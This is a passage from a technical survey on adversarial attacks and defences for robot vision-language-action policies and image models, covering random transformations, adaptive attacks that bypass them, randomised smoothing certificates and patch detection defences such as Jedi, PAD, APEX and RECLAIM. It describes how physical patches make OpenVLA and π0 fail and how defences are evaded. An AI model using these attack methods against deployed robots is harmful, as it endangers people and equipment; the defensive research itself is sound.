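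### Why noisy gradients made the defence look strong

The large gap on Imagenette came from the variance of the attacker's gradient. At each step the attacker averages over a few random draws, so the direction is partly wrong. For a well-behaved optimisation problem, the remaining error after $T$ steps is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradients differ from draw to draw. After 100 steps with $\sigma = 1$, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.1, so the noise accounts for most of the error. Halving the second term takes four times as many steps, or half the variation between draws.

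Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the noise in three ways. First, their improved attack averages the raw scores over all transformed copies and then widens the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the right one, so every copy counts equally. The standard attack computes a separate loss for each copy, and a few copies dominate the average because the usual loss gives hardly any gradient for copies that the network classifies confidently and correctly. Second, the improved attack gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that vary most between copies. Third, it uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps so that random errors partly cancel.

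All three mattered. Without momentum, the attack reduced accuracy only to 51%, and with momentum alone it reduced accuracy to 23%. AutoAttack, the standard suite, left accuracy at 85.5%, so testing with it would have made the defence look excellent.

Adding adversarial training to the random defence helped on CIFAR-10 but barely helped on Imagenette. The table shows each classifier's accuracy without an attack and under the strongest attack Sitawarin and colleagues used on it.

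| Classifier | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.4% | 0% | 95.1% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training alone | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |

Adversarial training needs strong attacks, and random transformations make these slower to compute because they add noise to the gradients. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before the classifier's accuracy levelled off, but Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 during training, so the classifier learned from weak examples. On both datasets, ordinary adversarial training without random transformations did better.

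There is some contrary evidence. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked the original BaRT on CIFAR-10 with a method that also combined averaging and momentum. Accuracy under attack was 3.4% with one transformation per image, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. More randomness made the attack less effective, but these figures can't show whether it made the classifier more robust or just made the gradient noisier.

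### A 2025 retest and a new random defence

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) retested JPEG compression and BaRT on ImageNet with four networks and changes of at most 4/255. The attack combined BPDA with averaging over random draws. Accuracy with JPEG fell to 0% on all four networks. With BaRT, it ranged from 0% to 11.2% and was below 10% on three of the four.

Guesmi and Shafique ran this test to support their own defence, DRIFT, which places one of four small trained filters, chosen at random, in front of the classifier. They argue that older random defences failed because the gradients through different transformations point in similar directions, so an attacker can average them to find a direction that works. They train their filters so that these gradients point in different directions, and report 48% to 64% accuracy under adaptive attacks, with little loss on clean images.

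This claim needs a harder test. The main attack took only five random draws per step. When Guesmi and Shafique raised the number to 20 on one network, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 38.6%, and almost six points of that drop came from the last doubling, from 10 to 20. The attack also ran for only 40 steps, far fewer than Sitawarin and colleagues needed. DRIFT is designed to make gradients disagree, and the resulting noise hinders the same kind of search that misled BaRT's designers. An attacker who has the weights could avoid this sampling noise by computing the gradient through all the filters, since there are only four. The experiments also tested only faint changes to digital images, not patches.

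### A patch that already works from many angles

Attackers are even more likely to be prepared for random changes when the attack is physical. To make a patch work on a real robot, an attacker will usually have optimised it with EOT for changes in distance, angle, light and focus. Many of the defender's transformations resemble these changes. Resizing is like a change in distance, padding shifts the pattern as a camera movement would, and blur is like poor focus. The attacker may therefore have prepared for much of the defence without knowing it exists.

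JPEG has no such everyday counterpart, but an attacker who prepares for one kind of change can also defeat another. In the segmentation experiments of Arnab and colleagues, a pattern optimised to survive random colour noise reduced the overlap to 17.2 when the defender used JPEG, slightly more damage than a pattern optimised for JPEG caused. The pattern optimised for JPEG, however, did poorly against conversion to grey. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that an attacker who assumes strong random noise can also defeat compression. Both results concern faint changes to a whole image, but they suggest that preparing for a broad range of changes helps an attacker more than knowing the exact defence.

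A moving robot also gives the attacker many attempts. Suppose the random changes neutralise a patch in nine frames out of ten, independently of each other. Over 20 frames around the moment of the grasp, the chance that the patch gets through at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88 .$$

The policy can often correct one bad movement, but less easily one that closes the gripper too early.

### What the altered image costs the robot

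Mild transformations have little effect on performance on clean images in some tasks. In the segmentation experiments, none of the four transformations changed the score on clean images by more than about 2%. Stronger ones can reduce accuracy much more. With ten BaRT transformations, the four networks in Guesmi and Shafique's retest classified only 38% to 64% of clean images correctly. With JPEG compression at quality 50, three of them classified at least 74% correctly and the fourth 45%, so an operator can't assume that a setting that suits one network will suit another.

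Transformations that move objects within the image cause a further problem for robots. Shifting or rotating a photograph of a cup does not change a classifier's correct answer, but for a robot arm with a fixed camera, the cup's position in the image determines where the gripper should go, so a random shift can turn a correct movement into a wrong one. Arnab and colleagues avoided this problem in segmentation by choosing only transformations that leave every object in place. For the same reason, JPEG compression and blur suit robots better than random resizing and padding, or the parts of BaRT that crop and rotate. Training the policy on shifted images could make it more tolerant of them, but the defence could then no longer simply be added to a finished model.

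### Tests on robot policies

Few studies have tested defences of this kind directly on robots. Three from 2026 tested them on VLAs, but comparable tests on drones or driving models are hard to find.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the designers of UADA, optimised patches on the first 30 frames of a LIBERO rollout and left them in place for the rest. OpenVLA failed in 81.0% of rollouts with no defence, 79.2% with JPEG compression at quality 60 and 80.2% with blur. They had not adapted the patches to either defence, so an attacker would not have needed to know about the defence to succeed. On a real arm, a printed patch cut success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, but they did not test the defences there.

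Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, and optimised each patch over many frames and placements. They tested the attack on OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, and report that it remained effective under common defences that transform the image. This may be partly because such transformations are meant to preserve ordinary pictures. Not all of the failures are due to the attack, since a harmless picture in the scene also raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%.

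JPEG compression did much better in Tae and Lee's (2026) tests of *DRIFT*, an attack that shares only its name with the defence above. π0 produces a movement by refining random numbers in ten steps. Tae and Lee optimised a patch to disturb the first step and placed it over the gripper in the wrist camera's image, where it covered about 2% of the picture. Without a defence, the patch made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

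At JPEG quality 75 and above, the patch remained largely effective on the Spatial and Object suites. At quality of about 50 to 60 and below, it caused at most 12% of tasks to fail on three of the four suites. On the Long suite, it still caused 16% to 21% to fail, even at quality 10. Clean success stayed between 71% and 100% across all suites and settings, so the robot could still complete most tasks with compressed images, although the low end is well below the 87% to 98% that π0 achieved on uncompressed images.

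The contrast with OpenVLA may come from the patches as much as from the models. A patch fixed to the gripper always looks much the same to a wrist camera, so Tae and Lee did not need to make theirs robust to changing views. Their patch was also smaller than those of Wang and colleagues. Tae and Lee found that the attack's success depended sharply on how far the patch's colours could depart from plain grey. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 gave an attack success rate of at most 8.2%, while a limit of 0.1 gave 97%. Compression might therefore stop such a patch by weakening it only moderately.

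Tae and Lee also ran an adaptive test, which the other two VLA studies had less reason to do because their patches already got through. JPEG compression at quality 50 had cut the attack's success to 2%. When they included the compression in the attack's optimisation, success rose to 28.7%, so JPEG kept much of its benefit against this attacker. But this result comes from a single adaptive attack, and the tuned random defence on Imagenette also looked strong until somebody found a less noisy way to attack it.

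## Voting over noisy copies: what randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common output. Unlike the random defences in the previous section, it comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result. This holds even against an adaptive attacker who has the weights and a better way of computing gradients. How useful the method is to a robot depends on how large a change the proof covers, how long the vote takes, and whether voting can work for movements at all.

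### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$, which outputs the class that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image $x$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\eta$ adds a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve, to every colour value in the image. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those numbers, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

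Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ gives class A to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then $g$ outputs A for every altered image $x+\delta$ that satisfies

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts the share $p$ into a number of standard deviations, for example 0 for 50% and 2.33 for 99%. $R$ is the certified radius. With more than two classes, the same formula works if A gets more than half the votes, because the other classes can count as one.

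The proof has four steps:

1. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$. Altering the image by $\delta$ shifts the cloud by the length of $\delta$ but does not change its shape.
2. The only known fact about $f$ is that it gives A on a share $p$ of the original cloud. So the proof looks for the worst classifier that fits this fact, the one that loses the most votes for A when the cloud shifts.
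3. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies this classifier. It divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and gives the wrong answer everywhere beyond it.
4. The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, and the shift brings the cloud's centre closer to it by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The share of votes for A is then $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary.

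With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58. A change of length 0.3 would at worst lower A's share of the votes from 99% to 87%, so A would still win.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about $f$, because any longer change would fool some classifier with the same vote share. The formula guarantees only that the output stays the same, so if the smoothed model misreads a clean image, it will misread the slightly altered ones in the same way.

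### Estimating the vote share

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. To be safe, the defender puts a lower confidence bound on $p$ into the formula instead of the observed share. If all $n$ copies give the same answer, the bound is

$$p \ge \alpha^{1/n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. If the true share were any lower, a unanimous vote would have a probability of less than $\alpha$.

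With 100 unanimous copies and 99.9% confidence, the bound on $p$ is about 0.933, which gives a radius of about 0.37 at $\sigma = 0.25$. The bound rises slowly with more copies. Reaching 0.99 takes 688 unanimous copies, and 100,000 give a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate on ImageNet, which took 110 seconds per image on one graphics card. They also trained the network on noisy images, because an ordinary network often misclassifies them. An operator who wants to smooth a robot policy would therefore probably have to retrain it. The table shows the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly, and the share for which it also had a certificate of at least the stated radius.

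| Radius | Noise level σ | Correct, no attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Taking the vote without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain often by pushing the vote towards a tie, even when the change is within the radius. A robot therefore needs a safe way to act when the classifier abstains.

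### Why the guarantee does not reach a patch

An adversarial patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 7,500 colour values. If it changes each value by 0.5, half the full range, its length is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{7500} \approx 43 ,$$

about 75 times the radius of 0.58 in the example. A patch of this size would fall within the radius only if it changed each value by less than about two brightness steps out of 255.

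More noise would increase the radius, but with $p = 0.99$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 18.6 to cover the patch. That is more than 18 times the difference between black and white. If the camera software clipped the values to between 0 and 1 as usual, about 98% of them would end up at exactly 0 or 1. A white pixel's values would end up at full brightness 50% of the time and a black pixel's 48%. No policy could find a cup in such an image. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, $\sigma$ would have to be above 11.

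A better network could not solve this problem either. Suppose a cup also covers 50 × 50 pixels and differs from the table behind it by 0.5 in every value. The images with and without the cup are then 43 apart. If the robot has to act differently on the two images, their certified radii can total at most 43, because otherwise some image between them would need both outputs. A guarantee based on length alone can't cover every patch of this size and still let the robot respond to objects of the same size and contrast.

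Higher resolution does not strengthen the guarantee against a patch. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. But doubling the resolution also doubles the L2 norm of the change made by a patch that covers the same part of the scene, which cancels the gain.

The certified radius is small even compared with the faint changes that the theorem suits best. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 2/255 produces a change of length about 3.0. At that radius, only 12% of the ImageNet test images were both correctly classified and certified.

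A vote over noisy copies might also weaken some patches that the guarantee doesn't cover, but this has to be tested with attacks designed to beat the vote, as with any other random defence.

### Voting on robot commands

If one call to the policy takes about 265 milliseconds and the calls run one after another, a robot that makes 100 calls for each movement will take about 26 seconds per movement. A rollout of 200 movements would take nearly an hour and a half. Raising the bound on $p$ to 0.99 would increase the time to about three minutes per movement.

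*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to reduce the computation that smoothing requires and to apply it to models that generate text. The original theorem needs a fixed list of classes, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Some robots avoid this problem because they accept only a short list of commands, each of which can count as a class. For the Stretch 3, a wheeled service robot with one arm, the list includes driving forward, turning left slowly, raising the arm and closing the gripper. A simple program can correct typos in the model's output before the vote.

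For free text, a second language model judges which answers mean the same thing. This judge makes mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues correct for them. Suppose there are two possible answers and the judge confuses them at a rate $\epsilon$ in both directions. The share $q$ that the judge reports and the true share $p$ are then related by

$$q = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\,\epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon} .$$

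With a reported share of $q = 0.90$ and an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the true share $p$ is about 0.944. Random mistakes pull the reported share towards one half, so $q$ is a safe lower estimate of $p$ as long as $q$ is above one half and the judge is right more often than not. Using $q$ directly is also wiser than correcting it with a guessed error rate, because too high a guess overstates $p$.

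The weak point is the assumption that the judge errs equally in both directions. Suppose 60% of the answers truly match, and the judge accepts all of them and 30% of the rest. The measured share will then be 72%, and the certificate will be too strong. An attacker who can influence the wording of the answers might try to cause this kind of error.

To reduce the number of copies, Seferis and colleagues estimated how much of the radius a smaller sample preserves. If most vote shares are above about 0.7, the average radius from $n$ copies, as a fraction of the radius from unlimited copies, is roughly

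$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $z$ is about 3.3 for 99.9% confidence. The formula gives 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. In their experiments, 100 copies gave about half the average radius that 10,000 did.

They also ran the copies in parallel on four A100 graphics processors. Running up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, almost the same as a single answer, while 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The shorter times could suit a service robot that chooses its next command every few seconds. However, 50 unanimous copies at $\sigma = 0.25$ give a radius of only about 0.28, so using fewer copies saves time but makes the guarantee even smaller.

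Seferis and colleagues tested two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA 1.6 and Llama 3.2, on harmful requests accompanied by a picture. The vote was on whether the answer was harmful, and the certificate covered small changes to the picture. None of these experiments involved a robot or a VLA, so the results support the sampling formula and the timings but don't show whether a robot could complete a task with noisy images.

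### Why movements are harder to vote on

Most VLAs output a detailed movement instead of a named command. In principle, the noisy copies could vote separately on each of OpenVLA's seven numbers, choosing among 256 bins. But if the votes for each number spread evenly over ten neighbouring bins, each bin gets a tenth of them and none has a majority. The simple formula then gives no certificate, even though all the copies proposed nearly the same movement. Seven separate votes could also combine into a movement that none of the copies proposed.

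π0 outputs continuous numbers, so two noisy copies will almost never agree exactly. Averaging them can produce a bad movement when there are two good ways around an object, as the previous section explained. The median is an alternative that comes with a guarantee of a different kind. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply percentiles to the scores of game-playing programs, and the same mathematics works for a single number in a movement. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the attacker's change has length 0.25, the attacked median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs on noisy clean images.

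If those percentiles are a few millimetres apart, the interval between them is a useful limit on the error. But if the policy goes left of the cup on some copies and right on others, the interval covers both routes and everything between them. For the patch of length 43, the interval covers the policy's entire output range.

### Guarantees for a whole rollout

Even if all 200 movements have certificates, and each certificate has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 18%. If a single movement has no certificate, the attacker may be able to change it, and the robot will then see images that nobody has certified.

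Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by certifying the result of the whole attempt. The policy sees one noisy copy at each step and acts on it, with no vote, so there is almost no added delay. The attacker has a single budget $B$ for the whole attempt:

$$\sqrt{\lVert\delta_1\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\delta_2\rVert_2^2 + \dots + \lVert\delta_T\rVert_2^2} \;\le\; B ,$$

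where $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The attacker can save the budget for the moments that matter most. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability $p$ when there is no attack, then

$$P(\text{success under attack}) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

The formula closely resembles the one for a single image, but the proof is harder. An attacker who watches the robot can choose each change in response to the earlier noise, so the attacked observations no longer follow the original noise distribution shifted by a fixed amount. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker still can't push the success rate below the bound. In the worst case they consider, the attacker does just as well by using the whole budget to change one value in the first observation.

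They estimated $p$ in advance from 10,000 attempts at each of four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and the video games Pong and Freeway. The hill task has continuous actions, which this method can handle because it certifies only the final result. For the pole and for a single point of Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended policy's score under a real attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed computing the guaranteed average by direct optimisation instead.

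The method failed for a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. The theorem allows for environments where one disturbance ruins everything that follows, but in Pong a lost point hardly affects the next one. The attacker's budget needed to disturb the average point also grows with the length of the game, while the amount of noise the policy can tolerate stays the same.

Long robot tasks would have the same problem. Suppose a policy completes 95% of its rollouts with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$. An attack with a total budget of 0.25 could reduce this to 74% at worst. But a change of length 0.1 that stays in view for 200 frames uses a budget of $0.1\times\sqrt{200}\approx 1.4$, and the guaranteed success rate is then practically zero. The patch of length 43 would use about 610. The 10,000 attempts would also have to take place largely in simulation, so the certificate would apply to the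 simulator and not necessarily to the real arm.

Wu and colleagues certified each action, which requires more computation. Their method applies to programs that estimate the value of each available action and pick the one with the highest estimate. It averages these estimates over 10,000 noisy copies, then computes how large a change would be needed to make the second-best action score higher than the best. This took 2 to 9 seconds per step.

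The results depended heavily on the task and the training. In Freeway, policies trained to resist small changes reached certified radii of 1.6 to more than 2.0, while adding more noise hardly helped ordinary policies. In Pong, the suitable noise level was only about 0.01 to 0.03. The radius also varied during each point, and was largest when the ball was approaching the program's paddle and the right move was clear. It would be useful to know whether a robot's radius also grows near a grasp, or shrinks because a tiny shift of the gripper matters more there.

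Wu and colleagues use these radii to follow every action that an attacker of a given strength could cause, then every action possible after that, and take the lowest final score as the guarantee for the whole game. The search took between a few hours and five days for games of at most 200 steps. In the worst case the computation grows exponentially, and the search requires a short list of actions and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. They also offer a faster method based on noise over the whole game, but acknowledge that it does not hold against an attacker who adapts during play, a case that the proof by Kumar and colleagues does cover.

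### Several inputs at once

A VLA receives an instruction as well as an image, and a self-driving car may combine a camera with a depth sensor. Separate certificates for each input can't simply be added, because each one holds only if the other input is unchanged. A small change to the image and a small change to the instruction might each be harmless alone but cause an error together.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a single certificate that covers a limited number of changed words together with a limited length of change to the image. They tested it on a filter that judges combinations of text and pictures, and on tabular data, but not on robots. Since the image limit is still a length, the certificate is no better suited to patches.

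*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead limits the number of pixels the attacker can alter but allows any change to those pixels, which is much closer to a patch. The method keeps only a small random selection of pixels from each input and takes a vote over many such selections. If the selections usually miss the altered pixels, the attacker can affect only a minority of the votes. In tests on recognising emotion from video and sound, and on finding the road from a colour image and a depth image, it gave better guarantees than an earlier method designed for a single input.

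For a typical VLA patch, however, each selection could contain at most 13 pixels, which is far too few to guide a gripper. The patch covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and the theorem requires at least half of the selections to miss it, even if every selection gives the same answer before the attack. If the patch also alters the same area of a depth image, the 13 pixels have to be shared between the two images. Delattre and colleagues tried a similar method on their text and picture task, and it could not certify any examples.

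The number is so low because the calculation covers an attacker who can alter any 2,500 pixels in the image. A real patch is one connected block, so defences with guarantees designed for patches hide whole regions of the image instead of scattered pixels.

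## Finding a patch and removing it from the image

An adversarial patch leaves most of a robot's camera image unchanged, so some defences try to remove only the patch. They mark a suspicious region, then darken, grey out or repaint its pixels before the image reaches the policy. The operator doesn't have to retrain the policy or add noise to the whole image.

All of these defences assume that a patch differs from the rest of the scene, in how it looks or in how strongly it affects the model. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the observation that patches tend to be highly textured and unlike natural images. It trains a network to recognise patch pixels and repaints them with an average colour. But the observation only describes the patches that known attacks produce. An attacker can also print something like wood grain, and the defence fails if such a pattern still misleads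 the model.

### Abrupt edges and disorder

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, look for places where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. They measure the change at each pixel and rescale it to a value $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. They keep these values only in small windows where the average exceeds 0.1, set them to zero everywhere else, and compute

$$T(x) = x \odot \big(1 - \lambda\, g(x)\big) .$$

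Despite the method's name, this formula darkens pixels more than it smooths them. With $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with $g = 0.3$ loses 69% of its brightness, and a pixel with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black. A patch covering 2% of the image cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 75.61% to 11.00%, and the defence restored it to 70.90%. On clean images, the defence lowered accuracy to 71.05%.

Researchers disagree about how well the method withstands an attacker who knows about it. Naseer and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, which replaces the defence with a simple stand-in when computing gradients. The attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 88% without the defence. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) also found that BPDA lowered the method's accuracy by only about seven points. But in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020),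 Chiang, Ni and colleagues adapted their attack to the method, and accuracy fell from 78% to 14% with a 42 × 42 pixel patch and from 71% to 3% with a 60 × 60 patch.

The way the gradient was computed probably explains much of this gap. The usual approximation is to compute it as if the defence left the image unchanged, which is badly wrong inside a patch whose pixels are turning black. Chiang and colleagues computed the gradient through the darkening formula, so their attack could find patterns that still worked after darkening. Their goal was also easier, because any wrong label counted as a success, whereas Naseer and colleagues required a particular one.

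*Jedi* uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels in a small window are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with brightness level $k$. A perfectly even wall has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window spread equally over 256 levels has 8. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, found that the average entropy of patches was at least 30% higher than that of natural images, and that it rose as the attack optimised the patch. Since a forest naturally has more entropy than a clear sky, Jedi adjusts its threshold to each image. A small network trained on patch shapes then completes the outline, and Jedi fills the region from the edge inwards with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels.

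Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as found if its overlap with the region Jedi marked was more than half of the area the two covered together. Jedi found 87% to 93% of patches in three tests, but only 39% in a test with patches that resembled natural pictures. Tarchoun and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that limits the patch's entropy. It escaped detection but did much less harm, so they argue that an attacker can't easily make a patch both hard to detect and harmful.

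*IAP* (2025) casts doubt on this. It describes a patch that is hard for people to see and that got past Jedi and five other defences for image classifiers. The patch succeeded every time against SAC, a network trained to outline patches, while no other attack in the comparison succeeded more than 11.6% of the time. This shows that a harmful patch need not be conspicuous, although a pattern this faint might not survive printing and a robot's camera.

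### Regions that do not fit their surroundings

PAD, from 2024, uses two cues that don't depend on a patch's shape or style. As *PAD* describes them, the content of a patch is unrelated to what surrounds it, and its image quality differs because somebody made it separately. PAD measures the relation between neighbouring blocks of the image with mutual information:

$$I(P;Q) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)} .$$

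Here $p(u,v)$ is the share of positions where block $P$ has brightness $u$ and its neighbour $Q$ has brightness $v$. The result is zero if the brightness in one block doesn't help predict the brightness in the other. It is lower where a patch interrupts a surface, such as a tabletop, that would otherwise continue from one block to the next. PAD combines this measure with one based on image compression. It then gets an exact outline of the patch from SAM, a general model that divides pictures into objects, and paints the region black.

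*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (APEX; Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea for object detectors, which find and label things in a picture. APEX first crops the image around anything that might be a person, even if the detector is only 10% confident, so that it doesn't miss a tiny patch in a large scene. It blurs each crop before measuring mutual information, because blurring fades natural textures more than it fades a patch. A second map marks abrupt changes in the direction and strength of edges. SAM then outlines the patch, and LaMa, a ready-made repair network, repaints the region.

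With flower-shaped patches, one detector scored 15.7 out of 100 without a defence, 60.2 with PAD and 76.8 with APEX. In a physical test at one metre, APEX cut the success rate of a printed patch against the same detector from 29.7% to 3.7%. APEX took 7 to 9 seconds per image on one graphics processor.

Wang, Ni and colleagues also trained three adaptive patches, and APEX did only slightly worse against them. These attacks were probably weak, though. The term meant to defeat the mutual information check made the patch match the average colour and contrast of its background, but two unrelated textures can match in both and still have no mutual information. None of the added terms directly targeted the edge map. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of fault in earlier evaluations.

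### Repair with a diffusion model

A diffusion model creates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. DIFFender, a defence from 2024, uses a diffusion model both to find a patch and to repaint it, with a different text prompt for each task. The repaired region can look natural, but the model may invent things that were not there. An invented cup handle, for example, could be worse for a robot arm than a plain grey square. Wang, Ni and colleagues chose LaMa partly to reduce this risk.

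Finding the patched region may matter more than how the defence fills it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared black, grey and repainted fillings across nine defences in their supplementary tests. Black did better than grey and the results of repainting varied, but the choice made little difference overall.

### Nine defences against the same patches

Those tests come from the broadest comparison so far, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which mainly used patches that hide people from 11 detectors. It reports average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or detects people who aren't there. The table shows six of the nine defences that try to find and remove the patch. The worst case is the lowest score across all combinations of patch and detector.

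| Defence | Main cue | No patch | Patches, average | Patches, worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| Local gradient smoothing | Abrupt changes in brightness | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.8 s |
| Jedi | Entropy | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s |
| PAD | Poor fit with surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | 32 s |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12 s |
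| NutNet | Poor reconstruction | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s |
| SAC | Resemblance to known patches | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s |

NutNet uses a network that reproduces only ordinary images well, and masks the regions it reproduces badly. The entries for DIFFender and local gradient smoothing need some caution, because Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild DIFFender from incomplete code and replaced the darkening step of local gradient smoothing with the same filling the other defences used.

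NutNet restored detection best even though it was only average at outlining patches. PAD did well on digital images but did worse than many other defences on photographs of printed patches, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. A robot arm could have a similar problem if a defence painted over the object the arm should pick up.

SAC handled unfamiliar patch patterns poorly. It scored 4.2 against one kind of patch that was missing from its training data. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a more varied set of patches, which still excluded that kind, it scored 71.3.

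It is unclear whether a patch must do less damage if it is to look natural. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, two attacks that produce natural-looking patches mostly got past the defences, but they did little damage even without a defence, leaving the score above 70. Wang, Ni and colleagues tested the same two attacks and measured undefended scores between 20 and 30, about as bad as with conspicuous patches. The studies may have used different patch sizes and positions.

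Zheng and colleagues also adapted attacks to each defence. SAC was easy to bypass, and so was local gradient smoothing once they made the patch smoother. PAD, DIFFender and Jedi were harder to bypass. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model and DIFFender's to the randomness of diffusion, both of which make gradients hard to use. Resistance of this kind is weak evidence of robustness, as it is for random image transformations. They had no usable gradient for PAD, so they only forced the patch to resemble its surroundings. Jedi's result is a little more convincing, because lowering a patch's entropy to evade Jedi seemed to make the patch itself less harmful.

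### RECLAIM: trial edits on a moving robot

Repainting a patch is harder for a robot's camera feed than for a single photograph, because the robot's arm moves and may soon pass in front of the repainted region. RECLAIM, the defence by Zhu and colleagues, is designed for this setting and relies on the policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the result.

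Patches attract attention, but so do the gripper and the object it should grasp. An older defence for classifiers, digital watermarking, masked whatever influenced the model most. When Naseer and colleagues tested it, accuracy on clean images fell from 75.61% to 52.77%, because the most influential region of a clean image is usually the object itself. RECLAIM therefore tests each suspicion before acting on it:

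1. It tracks the average attention $\mu_i$ on each cell $i$ of the image and how much it varies, $\sigma_i$. The ratio $S_i = \mu_i/\sigma_i$ is high where attention stays strong over time. From the joint readings, RECLAIM computes how much of each cell the arm covers, $G_i$, and lowers the score there:

$$E_i \;\propto\; \big(S_i - \min_j S_j\big)\, e^{-G_i} .$$

A cell that the arm covers completely keeps 37% of its score. Up to five high-scoring regions go forward.

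2. It tries nine edits on each region, including grey filling, blur and repainting from nearby pixels, and runs the policy on the edited images. It then ranks the edits by

$$J = r + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s + |\Delta H|} ,$$

where $r$ is the share of the region's attention that the edit removes, $\Delta H$ is the fall in the policy's uncertainty about its next movement, and $s$ reflects ordinary variation. If attention on a region drops from 40% to 8%, $r$ is 0.8. The uncertainty term can change the score by at most 0.3. A different type of edit must also leave attention on the rest of the scene nearly the same. If no edit qualifies, the policy receives the original image.

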